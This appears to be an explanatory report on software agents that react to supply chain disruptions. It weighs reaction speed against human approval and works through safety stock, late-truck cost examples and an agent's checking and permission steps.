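# Automated agents that respond to supply chain disruptions: speed of reaction and human oversight

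## From planning rounds to agents that act at once

A supply chain is the network of companies, factories, warehouses and carriers that turns materials into goods and delivers them to buyers. Running one requires daily decisions about how much to order, what to make, where to keep stock and which truck carries it. Most companies make these decisions in rounds, in which software recomputes the plan overnight or at the end of the week and people work through the result in the morning. An agent here means software that reads operational data, chooses an action and carries it out, and that can act without waiting for a round. For example, it can rebook a late truck within minutes of the carrier's message. IBM's vendor page *AI agents in the supply chain* presents this as a move from periodic planning cycles to continuous sensing and response. But part of the delay in planning rounds comes from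 a person checking decisions before they take effect, and anyone who sets up an agent has to decide how much of that checking to keep.

### An ordinary week of batch planning

Batch planning means recomputing orders, stock and transport at fixed times, separated by the planning interval R. Manufacturers mostly use material requirements planning. The software multiplies the number of finished products the company intends to make by the quantity of each part in a product, then subtracts the stock on hand and the orders already on their way. It proposes to buy or make whatever is still short, early enough to cover the lead time L, the time from placing an order to receiving the goods.

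Infor's *MRP* page, part of the manual for one such planning package, describes the routine. Overnight, when few people are changing records, the software schedules open jobs, updates parts lists and lead times, computes how many of each product to finish in each period, then works out the requirements. In the morning, the planner responds to the exception messages, decides which orders must go out, and "firms" them, which turns the software's proposals into commitments.

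An invented factory assembles 100 garden pumps a day, each with one purchased motor. On Friday the sales team sets a forecast of 500 pumps for the coming week. Sunday night's planning run starts with 320 motors in stock and a truck due early on Thursday with 400 more. It subtracts 100 motors a day, which leaves 220 on Monday evening, 120 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday and, after the delivery, 320 on Thursday (20 + 400 − 100). The run projects no shortage, so it sends no message. On Monday the buyer sends out the purchase orders the run proposed for later weeks, and the transport planner books trucks for Friday's pump shipments.

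At 10:00 on Tuesday, the motor supplier emails that its truck will arrive a day late. A purchasing clerk enters the new date in the order, as she does for dozens of similar emails. That night, the planning run shows that only 20 of the 100 motors needed on Thursday will be available. The shortage of 80 appears on the planner's list on Wednesday morning.

SAP's *Rescheduling Check*, a documentation page from the largest maker of such software, explains where a line like that comes from. When a requirement is not covered, the software looks for a confirmed delivery dated somewhat later that could cover it. If it finds one, it displays "bring process forward" with a proposed date, and it proposes a new order only for what that delivery cannot supply. It also looks for deliveries that nobody needs on their present date, and displays "postpone" if a later requirement could use them or "cancel"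 if none could. All of these are proposals to a person, or at some companies to two people. Oracle's *Integrating Action Messages* describes a planner who releases a change to a purchase order and a buyer who then approves or rejects it.

These lists get long, so companies filter them. SAP's software has tolerances for cases where the plan already contains a buffer. If a shift falls within the tolerance, the software creates no message, even though a rescheduling proposal may exist. Nethi, a process lead at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, gives the example of a plant that sets the tolerance at three workdays for bringing a delivery forward and fifteen for pushing one back. With that setting, the pump factory's planner would have received no message about the motors, because a one-day shift is within the tolerance even when it stops the line.

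Supermarkets also plan at regular intervals. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes category managers who pull sales data weekly or monthly and email their forecasts to procurement. In the process it describes, buyers then prepare orders for approval, staff chase suppliers by phone for confirmations and delivery slots, and distribution coordinators plan each day's store deliveries in a spreadsheet. When stock arrives short or a vehicle drops out, the coordinators revise the plan by hand, and the dispatch window may close before they finish. This account is general, includes no measurements, and comes from researchers proposing to automate the work, so it probably makes manual planning look worse than it usually is.

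Companies plan nightly partly because of computing limits. Microsoft explains in training material for its Dynamics 365 software that planning used so much computing capacity that companies ran it after hours, mostly no more than once a day. Microsoft says its newer engine is around fifty times faster for most customers and cuts runs from hours to minutes, so a company can plan repeatedly during the day. That reduces R, but the list still waits until someone reads it. A planning round also matches all demand against all stock at once, which prevents the same motors from being assigned to two orders, and speed alone does not provide this benefit.

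### Fluctuations and large disruptions

The late truck is a fluctuation, a small and frequent deviation from plan. A closed port is not, but definitions of "disruption" often cover both. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (2022) uses a definition from Craighead and colleagues, which describes disruptions as "unplanned and unanticipated events" that disturb the normal flow of goods and expose firms to operational and financial risk. That definition covers a late truck as well as an earthquake. This report uses the term just as broadly, to mean any event that makes the current plan unworkable or costly. A fluctuation therefore becomes a disruption when the buffer is too thin to absorb it, as happened with the motors.

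*Reliable design of an integrated supply chain with expedited shipments* (2015) draws a more useful distinction for deciding what to automate, between the loss of a facility through flood, power outage or labour action and the everyday uncertainty of freight times and customer demand. Everyday fluctuations are the usual candidates for an agent. They are frequent, so a company has records from which to write rules, train software and test it. The remedies are few and known beforehand: another carrier, another warehouse or a second supplier already under contract. A wrong choice often costs no more than a freight charge. A company has no such records for the loss of a factory, and the response is often a negotiation or a decision about which customers to let down. In a simulation by Li and Zobel, which *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* summarizes, demand surges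 and supplier shutdowns did the most damage and transport disruptions did rather little, which fits this division.

The difficulty is that the line is easier to draw afterwards. The first sign of a closed port may well be one late truck.

### Four kinds of agent, and why the older ones stayed in the laboratory

The simplest agent follows fixed rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action." Microsoft's *planned order firming* page describes one such rule. A company using the software sets a time fence, and each planning run automatically firms every planned order dated inside it, without waiting for the planner's approval. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, even in cases its writer did not foresee.

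An optimizing agent has an objective, such as the lowest sum of purchasing, transport, storage and late-delivery costs, and a set of constraints, such as truck capacity. It searches the plans that meet those constraints for one that does well on the objective. Its choices are only as good as the cost figures it is given. If the penalty for a stopped production line is set too low, the agent will let the line stop because that plan has a lower calculated cost.

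A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that software learns from data or by trial and error, usually in a simulation that rewards low cost. Nobody writes the mapping, and it may be hard to describe afterwards. Researchers have used this approach, called reinforcement learning, to control inventory and to set safety stock, the stock a company holds above expected demand to cover uncertainty.

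The newest kind of agent is a language model with tools. The model, trained on large amounts of text, can interpret a supplier's email, and the tools let it query a stock database or submit a purchase order. Such agents can handle work that arrives as prose, but they are also unpredictable in new ways. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that they can outperform human teams at replenishment and still be unreliable out of the box. In *Helicase*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite other researchers' warnings that the models inherit managers' biases and can be confidently wrong when nothing verifies their decisions. In practice, systems combine several kinds of agent. For example, a language model may read the email, pass the routing problem to an optimizer, and follow a fixed rule that limits spending.

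Software agents for supply chains are decades old, and only the language models are new. Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021), in *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, reviewed 132 papers on such agents, the earliest from 1993. That year Sandholm described a system in which dispatch centres of different companies shared out vehicle routes automatically. One agent announced a delivery task, other agents bid for it, and the agent that had announced it awarded the job. By 2012 Bearzotti and colleagues had agents that corrected deviations from a production plan while the plan was running, which is close to what vendors now sell.

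Little of this seems to have reached industry, though that is hard to check. Planning software is proprietary, and Xu and colleagues point out that surveying managers does not help, since managers cannot see which functions run on agents. Xu and colleagues cite several reasons from Mařík and McFarlane, writing in 2005: agents cost more to deploy than central planning software, engineers preferred central solutions anyway, companies lacked common standards for exchanging knowledge, the systems scaled badly, few commercial products existed, and firms worried about trust and security. The research also lacked shared test problems, so each team built a bespoke system that nobody could compare with earlier ones. Xu and colleagues found no research on error handling in these systems, despite nearly thirty years of proposals to let software place orders.

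Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, add that the older agents depended on handcrafted rules, structured data and fixed message formats, and so coped poorly with unforeseen situations. Language models ease that problem, although reading emails better does not address the objection about trust. Companies have begun to use them; Trumpler and colleagues mention Walmart, which has automated negotiations with many of its smaller suppliers.

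### Where the time goes

Decision latency is the time from an event to the action taken on it. It has four parts:

decision latency = detection + choice + approval + execution

In the pump factory, the supplier's email came at 10:00 on Tuesday and the shortage appeared on the planner's list at 7:00 on Wednesday, 21 hours later. Suppose the planner reads the list, makes some calls and chooses an express van by 10:00, the buyer approves the cost at 13:00, and the booking takes half an hour. The table compares this with an agent that needs a minute for each step, with and without the same three-hour wait for the buyer. All the times are invented.

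| Part | Planning round | Agent, buyer approves | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 21 h | 1 min | 1 min |
| Choice | 3 h | 1 min | 1 min |
| Approval | 3 h | 3 h | none |
| Execution | 30 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 27 h 30 min | 3 h 3 min | 3 min |

Suppose now that the express carrier accepts bookings until 16:00 and delivers on the second morning. A van booked by the cut-off on Tuesday arrives in time to save Thursday's production. The planning round books it at 13:30 on Wednesday, so it arrives on Friday, along with the late truck. The agent meets Tuesday's cut-off even if it waits three hours for the buyer's approval, because approval accounts for less than half of the planning round's delay.

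An agent can shorten all four parts. It can shorten approval by sending the buyer a prepared case with the price and the reason, or by dropping the step. But approval is the only one of the four that is oversight, so faster detection, choice and execution take away no one's chance to say no. They may still remove an informal check, because a planner who spends a morning on the phone about motors sometimes learns that the order itself was a mistake. The well-known automation stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whom *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites, are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. Approval is not among them, so a company that measures its agent against such a list could remove approval without noticing.

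### Who looks, and when

Human review of an agent takes three forms. Under approval before action, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. With a veto window, it announces an action and carries it out at a set time unless a person objects. Under review afterwards, it acts at once and a person checks all or some of its actions later. These forms closely resemble three of the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* reprints. At those levels, the computer executes a suggestion if the human approves, allows the human a restricted time to veto before it executes, or executes and then informs the human. The last of these is weaker than review afterwards because it requires only that the human be notified, not that anyone check the action.

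An agent that needs approval acts only if the buyer says yes, whereas an agent with a veto window acts unless the buyer objects in time. If the buyer is asleep, only the second agent books the van.

Many documents instead use the terms human in, on or out of the loop. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the loop means that the system cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, which matches approval before action. On the loop means that the system can normally act by itself, which covers both the veto window and review afterwards. But for its examples, which include spam filters and automated lending decisions, the guideline requires that people can override the decision afterwards, meaning they can replace it with another. Otherwise the human is out of the loop. By that standard, checking a freight booking after the van has arrived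 is no longer oversight of that booking, though it may improve the next one.

A hard limit, which many writers call a "guardrail", is a bound on the agent's actions that separate software enforces, such as a cap of €1,000 per booking. Unlike review, it doesn't involve a person, so it works at any hour. An instruction to a language model to spend less than €1,000 is not a hard limit, because the same model that might make the mistake has to obey it.

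Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. The supermarket system of Bandara and colleagues has wide authority, from forecasts through purchase orders to truck schedules, but limited autonomy, since a manager must approve each consequential step. The rule that firms orders inside a time fence has very little authority but complete autonomy within it. A company can set an agent's authority in a policy, but it has to observe the agent's autonomy, which shifts with the habits of the people around it. If the buyer starts approving every van without reading the request, the agent's autonomy grows even though its authority hasn't changed.

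Human review catches errors, but it takes time, and some options expire before it is finished. If the motor supplier had written at 14:00 instead of 10:00, the buyer's approval would have come just after 17:00, an hour too late for the van. An agent acting alone would have booked it at 14:03. But if the supplier had quoted the wrong order number, that agent would have paid for a van to fetch motors that were never late. The buyer might have caught the mistake, but would have heard about the booking only afterwards. A one-hour veto window would have worked in both cases, provided the buyer checked the screen between 14:00 and 15:00.

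## Working out what a faster reaction is worth

At the pump factory, a three-hour wait for approval was harmless at 10:00 but too long at 14:00, so the value of reacting an hour faster varies. A company can still estimate that value for itself, because the savings come mainly from holding less stock between planning rounds and from ordering cheap remedies while they are still available.

### Stock held between planning rounds

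When a company orders at fixed times, the usual formula for its safety stock is

safety stock = z × σ × √(L + R)

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, and L and R are in days. The service factor z is higher the less often the company is willing to run out. If demand follows a bell curve, z = 1.65 means the stock lasts until the next delivery about 95% of the time.

The formula adds L and R because each ordering decision has to cover demand until the next order can arrive. Suppose a company orders every Monday from a supplier who needs two days. This Monday's order arrives on Wednesday, and next Monday's arrives the Wednesday after, so this Monday's decision has to cover nine days of unknown demand. High and low days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, their variances add up to 9σ², so the standard deviation over nine days is 3σ rather than 9σ.

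In slides for an MIT logistics course, Caplice sums up the switch from ordering at any moment to ordering at fixed times as replacing L with R + L, where L is the lead time and R is the time between orders. In his example, the lead time is two weeks and the company orders every eight weeks. The standard deviation of demand is 258 units over two weeks and, by the square-root rule, 577 units over ten.

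A hypothetical warehouse sells an average of 100 units of a product a day, with σ = 40 and z = 1.65, so z × σ is 66 units. The table shows its safety stock with a nearby supplier and with an overseas one.

| Planning interval R | L = 2 days | L = 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 66 × √9 = 198 | 66 × √35 = 390 |
| 1 day | 66 × √3 = 114 | 66 × √29 = 355 |
| 1 hour | 94 | 349 |
| None (orders at any moment) | 93 | 349 |

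Going from weekly to daily planning saves 84 units, or 42%, with the nearby supplier, and 35 units, or 9%, with the overseas one. In both cases it shortens the period that stock must cover by six days, which is two thirds of the nearby supplier's nine days but only about a sixth of the overseas supplier's 35. An agent cannot shorten the voyage, so the warehouse still needs enough stock for four weeks of surprises while the goods are at sea, however often it replans.

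The bottom two rows matter most to anyone buying an agent. If planning already runs every hour, acting within seconds saves one more unit with the nearby supplier and almost nothing with the overseas one.

If a unit costs $10 a year to hold, daily planning is worth $840 a year for the first article and $350 for the second. These amounts are small for a single article but add up over ten thousand, so it helps to sort articles by value. *Stochastic Inventory II* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Bilkent University, advises continuous monitoring for A items, the few articles that account for most of the value. For the many cheap C items, it suggests long planning intervals and allows large safety stocks.

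### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that demand on different days is independent and has the same σ. If one busy week tends to follow another, uncertainty grows faster than the square root of time, and a shorter interval saves more than the table shows. The formula also assumes that every planning round can lead to an order. If the supplier's truck comes only on Tuesdays, R is still seven days even when planning runs every night.

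*Improving Supply Chain Performance* is a numerical study of a chain in which each tier orders on a fixed schedule. Flexible deliveries, which let a tier order whenever its stock fell to a set level, lowered costs more than real-time information about demand did. Lead times and the fixed cost of an order largely determined how much either change helped. A company that buys faster software but keeps its old delivery schedule may therefore get the smaller of the two gains.

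Lead times are also supposed to be constant. Willems (2001), in teaching notes on inventory, lists a reliable replenishment process among his assumptions, and late trucks violate it. If the lead time varies with a standard deviation of s days, and average daily demand is d, the formula becomes

safety stock = z × √((L + R) × σ² + d² × s²)

With s = 1 day, the warehouse needs 258 units from the nearby supplier under weekly planning and 201 under daily planning. The saving shrinks from 42% to 22%, because ordering more often does not make a truck less likely to be a day late.

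Safety stock is also only part of the inventory. A weekly order brings the warehouse 700 units, about half of which are on the shelves on average, while a daily order brings 100. Switching from weekly to daily orders therefore reduces average stock by another 300 units (350 − 50), more than the reduction in safety stock. But it also means 365 orders a year instead of 52, and possibly mostly empty trucks. Faster ordering affects the supplier too. The mathematical model in *Designing Information Delays in Supply Chains* (2026) shows that building a delay into a retailer's orders helps the supplier forecast them, but makes the retailer's inventory more volatile and its replenishment later.

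### A late truck and two remedies that expire

The stock formula averages over many ordinary days, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of a faster reaction to a single event in which a remedy is available at three o'clock and gone at five.

In another invented case, a factory expects a truck of parts at 14:00. At 13:00 the carrier reports that the truck will arrive at 23:00. The parts beside the assembly line will last until 20:00, and a stopped line costs $8,000 an hour. If nobody acts, the line stops for three hours and the factory loses $24,000.

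The factory can get parts in two ways. A transfer from another of its warehouses costs $1,200 and takes four hours, so the factory must order it by 16:00 for the parts to arrive by 20:00. An express van from the supplier costs $4,500 and takes two and a half hours, so the deadline for ordering it is 17:30. Parts that arrive after 20:00 still shorten the stop, and the table assumes that the line restarts as soon as they arrive.

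| Time of decision | Cheapest choice | Freight ($) | Stopped line ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:01 | Transfer | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 15:00 | Transfer | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 16:00 | Transfer | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 16:15 | Transfer, 15 minutes late | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 17:00 | Van | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 17:30 | Van | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 18:30 | Van, one hour late | 4,500 | 8,000 | 12,500 |
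| 20:00 or later | Nothing | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The cost is flat until 16:00, rises to $4,500 within about 25 minutes, stays there until 17:30 and then climbs by $8,000 an hour. It reaches $24,000 just before 20:00, because by then the van saves less than it costs. Waiting for a nightly planning run also costs $24,000, because by midnight the truck has arrived and there is nothing left to decide.

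An agent that acts in one minute saves $22,800 compared with the nightly run, and so does a planner who checks the carrier's messages every two hours. A vendor could truthfully credit the agent with the whole $22,800, even though the agent saves no more than that planner.

Waiting during the three hours before 16:00 can also be useful, because the carrier may revise its estimate. If the truck arrives at 19:00 after all, a transfer ordered at 13:01 will have wasted $1,200. Any review has to fit within the same three hours. Waiting until 15:59 would be too risky, though, because the warehouse may take longer than it promised.

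The signal will not always come at 13:00. To estimate the value of speed over a year, a company can take its past late deliveries, note when each signal came and which remedies were still open, and work out the cost for several reaction times. The next table shows this calculation, in dollars, for five invented trucks with the same remedies and deadlines as before.

| Signal at | Act in 1 minute | Act in 30 minutes | Act in 2 hours | Nightly run |
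|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 13:00 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 14:30 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4,500 | 24,000 |
| 15:45 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 6,500 | 24,000 |
| 17:00 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 16,500 | 24,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 11,300 | 29,900 | 120,000 |

Reacting within two hours instead of overnight saves $90,100. Cutting the reaction time from two hours to thirty minutes saves another $18,600. Cutting it from thirty minutes to one minute saves a further $2,000, all from the truck whose signal came fifteen minutes before the transfer's deadline. A company whose signals usually arrive close to a deadline would get very different totals, so it should use its own records. These should include false alarms, because an agent's responses to them also cost money.

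### Knowing how far the order has come

In the late-truck case, the factory had a reliable arrival time. Usually a company knows only that an order is on its way when it decides whether to pay for a second, faster one. Ippisch and Thiesse (2008), in *On the Economic Value of Supply Chain Visibility*, measured the value of knowing how far the first order has come.

Ippisch and Thiesse simulated a distributor that sells about ten units a day. Its regular supplier's delivery time varies and averages 2.5 days. A local supplier delivers emergency orders in exactly one day, at a fixed cost of €200 per order, compared with €100 for a regular order. Each unit in stock costs €10 a day, and each unit owed to a customer costs €500 a day. For every setting, the researchers ran 100 simulations, each covering ten years.

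When the distributor placed emergency orders based on its stock level alone, total costs were 5.3% lower than with regular orders only. Some of those emergency orders arrived after the regular delivery and were useless. Dividing the route into two tracked segments raised the saving to 15.2%. With 32 segments the saving was 16.6%, but going beyond eight brought no significant gain.

A single checkpoint helps this much because it lets the distributor use two different rules for emergency orders. In the best version with one checkpoint near the middle of the route, the distributor placed an emergency order when its stock fell to 13 units if the regular order had not yet passed the checkpoint. If the regular order had passed, the distributor waited until it owed customers five units. With two equal segments, the distributor needed about a tenth fewer emergency orders than with no tracking and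 still owed customers less.

The distributor reacted immediately in every version, so better information caused the whole difference. Ippisch and Thiesse used only one set of costs and left out the price of the tracking equipment, so the percentages won't apply to other companies. The early flattening seems more likely to hold elsewhere, since a company needs only enough detail to tell a useful emergency order from a useless one.

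*Inventory Control in a Spare Parts Distribution System with Emergency Stocks* calculates how long a local warehouse that has run out of a part should wait for a delivery already on its way. The alternative is to request the part from a support warehouse or a central one at extra cost. Using expected arrival times in this decision can bring a significant benefit. In *Dynamic expediting of an urgent order with uncertain progress*, Bertazzi and Mogre (2017) consider a supplier who tracks an urgent order in real time and adds or removes workers as the deadline approaches, weighing their cost against a penalty for finishing late. In both models, current information is valuable partly because it shows when not to intervene.

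### Replanning at every event or at fixed times

Software that reacts to every event can also replan too much. Vehicle routing researchers distinguish periodic re-optimization, which recalculates the routes at set intervals, from instant re-optimization, which recalculates them whenever the data change. *A Quick Response Algorithm for Dynamic Autonomous Mobile Robot Routing Problem* (2023) gives examples of both, including a method by Hong that tries to fit each new request into the routes as soon as it arrives. Even periodic re-optimization can be fast. *A general modeling and simulation framework for dynamic vehicle routing* (2024) reviews one study that updates pickups and deliveries every ten minutes and another that re-optimizes taxi routes every 30 seconds.

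Many systems fall between the two. Some replan when a vehicle reaches a stop, and others after a certain number of requests. The scheduling system in *An Optimization Framework for a Dynamic Multi-Skill Workforce Scheduling and Routing Problem* (2023) runs when enough new tasks have arrived or enough time has passed, whichever comes first. This avoids a run for every task, and the time limit restricts how long a lone task can wait.

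The savings from reacting faster depend on how good the original plan was. *Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands and Partial Reoptimization* (2022) tests a rule that lets a driver swap two neighbouring customers on the route when demand differs from what was expected. The savings could be significant when the original route had not been optimized with such swaps in mind, but they were modest against well-optimized plans for several vehicles, at least on the short routes in the study. A company that compares a new agent with a poorly optimized plan may therefore overestimate how much the agent itself saves.

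In *Evaluating periodic rescheduling policies using a rolling horizon framework*, Stevenson, Fukasawa and Ricardez-Sandoval simulated production scheduling at a real plant that analyses samples for customers and has nearly 200 distinct processes. New jobs arrived at random for 60 days, and the plant rescheduled anywhere from four times a day to once every five days. They ran ten random sets of jobs for each setting. The table shows how many times worse each policy did than the best one, on average, when the plant was moderately busy.

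| Rescheduling | Time to finish a job | Jobs on time, promised in a day | Promised in a week | Promised in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times a day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice a day | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Once a day | 1.24 | 2.55 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Every three days | 1.66 | 8.15 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Every five days | 2.08 | 11.06 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

When the plant promised results within a day, rescheduling four times a day got about eleven times as many jobs done on time as rescheduling every five days. When it promised them within a month, the difference was 5%. A delay in rescheduling matters less when the promised time is long, much as a delay matters less in the stock formula when lead times are long.

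When Stevenson and colleagues cut the plant's capacity to an eighth, the ranking reversed, and the plant finished more jobs when it rescheduled less often. They attribute this to better use of scarce machines. But in their simulation, the policy that reschedules every five days also plans five days ahead, while the one that reschedules four times a day plans only to the end of the day. The reversal may therefore come from planning further ahead rather than from rescheduling less often. A plant could plan further ahead and still reschedule often by making a new five-day plan every morning. The simulation also has no penalty for changing the schedule, which favours frequent changes.

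Stevenson and colleagues compared only fixed rescheduling intervals. They left out event-driven rescheduling because they expected little benefit from responding immediately to a new job, which does not make the existing schedule unworkable. In *Greedy randomized adaptive search for dynamic flexible job-shop scheduling*, Baykasoğlu, Madenoğlu and Hamzadayı simulated machine breakdowns, which do make a schedule unworkable, as well as cancelled orders, rush orders and changed due dates. They found that periodic rescheduling may still produce better schedules, although it responds later. A likely reason is that a periodic run can handle several changes together, while an event-driven run handles each as it comes.

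A threshold can keep some of the benefit of reacting quickly while limiting how often the schedule changes. In *Event-triggered Hybrid Energy-aware Scheduling in Manufacturing Systems* (2023), the software reschedules production only when a calculated score passes a set limit. With a high limit, it rescheduled twice, at an energy cost of 7.77 per job. A lower limit led to five reschedulings and a cost of 7.10, and a still lower one led to fourteen and 6.97. The first three extra reschedulings cut the energy cost by about 9%, and the next nine cut it by about 2%. All versions finished the same 25 jobs. Rescheduling at every time step took about nine times as much computing as the middle setting. The paper is inconsistent on whether this saved energy, because the text describes it as better but a table lists a cost of 8.27.

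Earlier findings on how often to reschedule are also mixed. According to Stevenson and colleagues, some studies found that rescheduling too often does harm, while others recommend doing it as often as possible, though the benefits may level off. They cite a review by Hozak and Hill, who attribute part of the disagreement to differences in how studies model demand and the cost of changing a schedule, and to the models' omission of people. A simulation may therefore favor a schedule that changes every ten minutes, even if a shift supervisor could not follow it.

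### What a planning agent changed at a large retailer

Field results are scarcer than simulation results. The most widely applicable figures come from *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by university researchers and staff of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. They gave planners a set of language-model agents that retrieve the department's standard procedure, write database queries and analysis code, and draft a plan. Another agent compares actual sales with the plan and recommends corrections.

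Qi and colleagues report that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time. They also report that the share of plans that deviated by less than 5% rose by 22%, and that the stock fulfilment rate, their measure of whether goods were available, rose by about 2–3%.

*Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini, 2025) describes the second figure as a 22% increase in plan accuracy, but it refers to the increase in the share of plans within 5%. Qi and colleagues do not specify whether they mean 22 percent or 22 percentage points. If half of the plans were within 5% before, the share would rise to 61% in the first case and 72% in the second. In either case, the average error of all plans could have fallen by much less than 22%, or not at all.

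The paper gives no evidence that speed caused the gains. Qi and colleagues compare the results with "the previous level", without a control group, and do not give the number of plans or the length of the trial. The 40% refers to planners' working time within a weekly cycle, and they do not report that the company planned more often or acted sooner on what it learned. The agents also changed how planners analysed the data, which could have improved the plans even if planning had taken just as long. The worked example is a sales target for the computer department for all of November, where a few hours' delay would hardly matter. A person also receives the recommendations, so the results do not show what an agent acting alone would achieve.

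Staff time and reaction time are easy to confuse in such reports. Gosmar and colleagues also cite a language-model system that cut the time for an audit by about 24%, which is again a saving in labour. That saving may well justify buying the system, but it should be counted separately from the $22,800 in the late-truck case.

A company could separate the two effects by running the same agent on two similar groups of products. It would act on the agent's plans immediately for one group, and for the other it would wait until the time when the planners used to finish theirs. Any difference between the groups in stockouts and freight bills would be due to speed.

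## How an agent handles a disturbance, step by step

An agent that reacts to new data within a minute reacts just as fast to a typing error. For example, a hypothetical warehouse sells 100 units of an article a day and buys them at $12 each from a supplier who delivers in 10 days. Its agent keeps enough units on hand and on order to cover demand during the lead time, so its target, ignoring safety stock, is 100 × 10 = 1,000 units. A clerk at the supplier updates the lead time on an online portal and types 100 instead of 10. The agent recalculates its target as 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, subtracts the 1,000 it already has, and orders the remaining 9,000 for $108,000.

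The supplier still delivers in ten days, so enough stock for 90 days of sales arrives all at once. If the clerk corrects the entry the next morning, the target drops back to 1,000, and the agent orders nothing more until the surplus is gone, about three months later.

After receiving a signal from the portal, a well-built agent checks whether the signal is plausible, matches it to orders and stock, estimates the consequences, and lists and scores the options. It then checks its permissions, executes its choice, confirms the effect and logs what it did. The warehouse's agent skipped the plausibility check, though its arithmetic was correct.

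### Receiving the signal and checking it

Signals arrive as data messages, portal entries, emails and phone calls. Fixed rules, optimizers and learned policies need this information in separate fields, such as an article number, a quantity and a date. A language model can also read free text and enter "we're looking at roughly two weeks" as 14 days, though it may miss that the supplier meant working days. Data messages can arrive twice, or in the wrong order, so that an old delivery date overwrites a new one. They can also give weeks where the receiving system expects days. A value that changes by a factor of exactly seven or ten is a typical sign of an error in the data. A feed that stops altogether is harder to notice, because unless someone counts the messages, the silence can be mistaken for a lack of problems.

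A format check at this point accepts 100 because it is a positive whole number. A plausibility check compares the lead time with the company's existing data. Suppose the supplier's last twenty deliveries took between 8 and 13 days, with a median of 10. If the agent had been set to hold any lead time above double or below half the median, it would have kept 10 in the plan and asked the supplier about the 100. This would have prevented the $108,000 order at almost no cost.

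Few agents would catch the error without such a rule. An optimizer uses its inputs as given and finds the best response to the wrong lead time. A learned policy trained on lead times of 5 to 20 days may do anything at 100, including order nothing, without raising an error. A language model may well flag 100 as odd, but it may also supply a reason that nobody reported, such as port congestion. So the fixed rule should check inputs before they reach any kind of agent. The rule will also hold some correct values. If most of the held values turn out to be right, the bounds are too tight, and people will start releasing values without checking them.

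An agent can also check by asking. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026), a large American freight broker, described agents that do this for missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one truck carries freight from up to 20 shippers. A pickup fails because the freight isn't ready or the truck got stuck in traffic. Staff used to search carriers' websites and make calls, and if they couldn't find out what had happened, they booked another truck. Often the freight still wasn't ready or had already gone when that truck arrived.

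Now one agent phones the carrier and another decides what to do next, and they can handle 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. The company says it has automated 95% of these checks, saves over 350 hours of manual work a day and has cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. In its press release, it doesn't explain how it measured these results or which next steps, if any, wait for a person. The reduction in trips is believable because the old process sent trucks without knowing whether there was anything to collect.

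### From the order book to a choice

The agent next has to find out which orders and stock a signal concerns. Rules and optimizers look up identifiers, and they fail when the supplier's part number differs from the buyer's or when one company counts in cases and the other in pieces. A language model can match "the small pump motor" to an item, but it can also pick the wrong motor or write a part number that looks right and doesn't exist. Letting the model search the database and choose from the results is safer than letting it write the number itself. Matching errors show up as signals with no matching order, negative stock or deliveries that the system counts twice.

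Matching gives the warehouse another chance to catch the typing error. If the supplier confirmed yesterday's order for delivery in ten days, today's figure of 100 days contradicts that confirmation.

Estimating the consequences means projecting stock forward day by day. An optimizer does this inside its model, while a simple rule may only compare stock with a threshold. A learned policy makes no explicit projection that anyone could inspect. A language model should use a calculator, since it can make arithmetic errors that are hard to notice in fluent text. With the false lead time, the projection shows ten days of stock followed by 90 days with none. A shortage that large from a single portal entry is a reason to stop and check. Comparing projections with the actual stock a week later is a simple way to find bad ones, and it requires no knowledge of how the agent works.

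The list of options depends heavily on the kind of agent. A fixed rule offers only the options its writer listed. An optimizer considers every combination its constraints allow. A learned policy is limited to the actions it had in training, so it can't order from a supplier who signed up last month. In *A Model-based Multi-agent Framework to Enable an Agile Response*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that earlier approaches required prior knowledge of the disruption. They built agents that use models to coordinate a response when a disruption occurs, and showed in a small simulated case that this was feasible. A language model can go further and suggest a substitute material or a supplier without a contract, but it can also suggest a supplier that has no factory. The list should always include waiting, which was free for the first hours of the late-truck case.

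The agent scores the options by assigning each a cost. Optimizers are built to do this, but they treat storing 9,000 surplus units as free if nobody entered a storage cost. A language model that grades options in words may rank them differently when somebody rephrases the request, so it should explain costs calculated elsewhere rather than generate its own.

### Permission, execution and confirmation

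Before the agent sends anything outside the company, separate software should check that the agent is allowed to take that action. Checking only the supplier, the item and the agent's right to order would have let the order for 9,000 units through, because the supplier has a contract and the agent buys this item every day. A spending cap, or a rule that holds any order above ten times the usual 100 units, would have stopped it.

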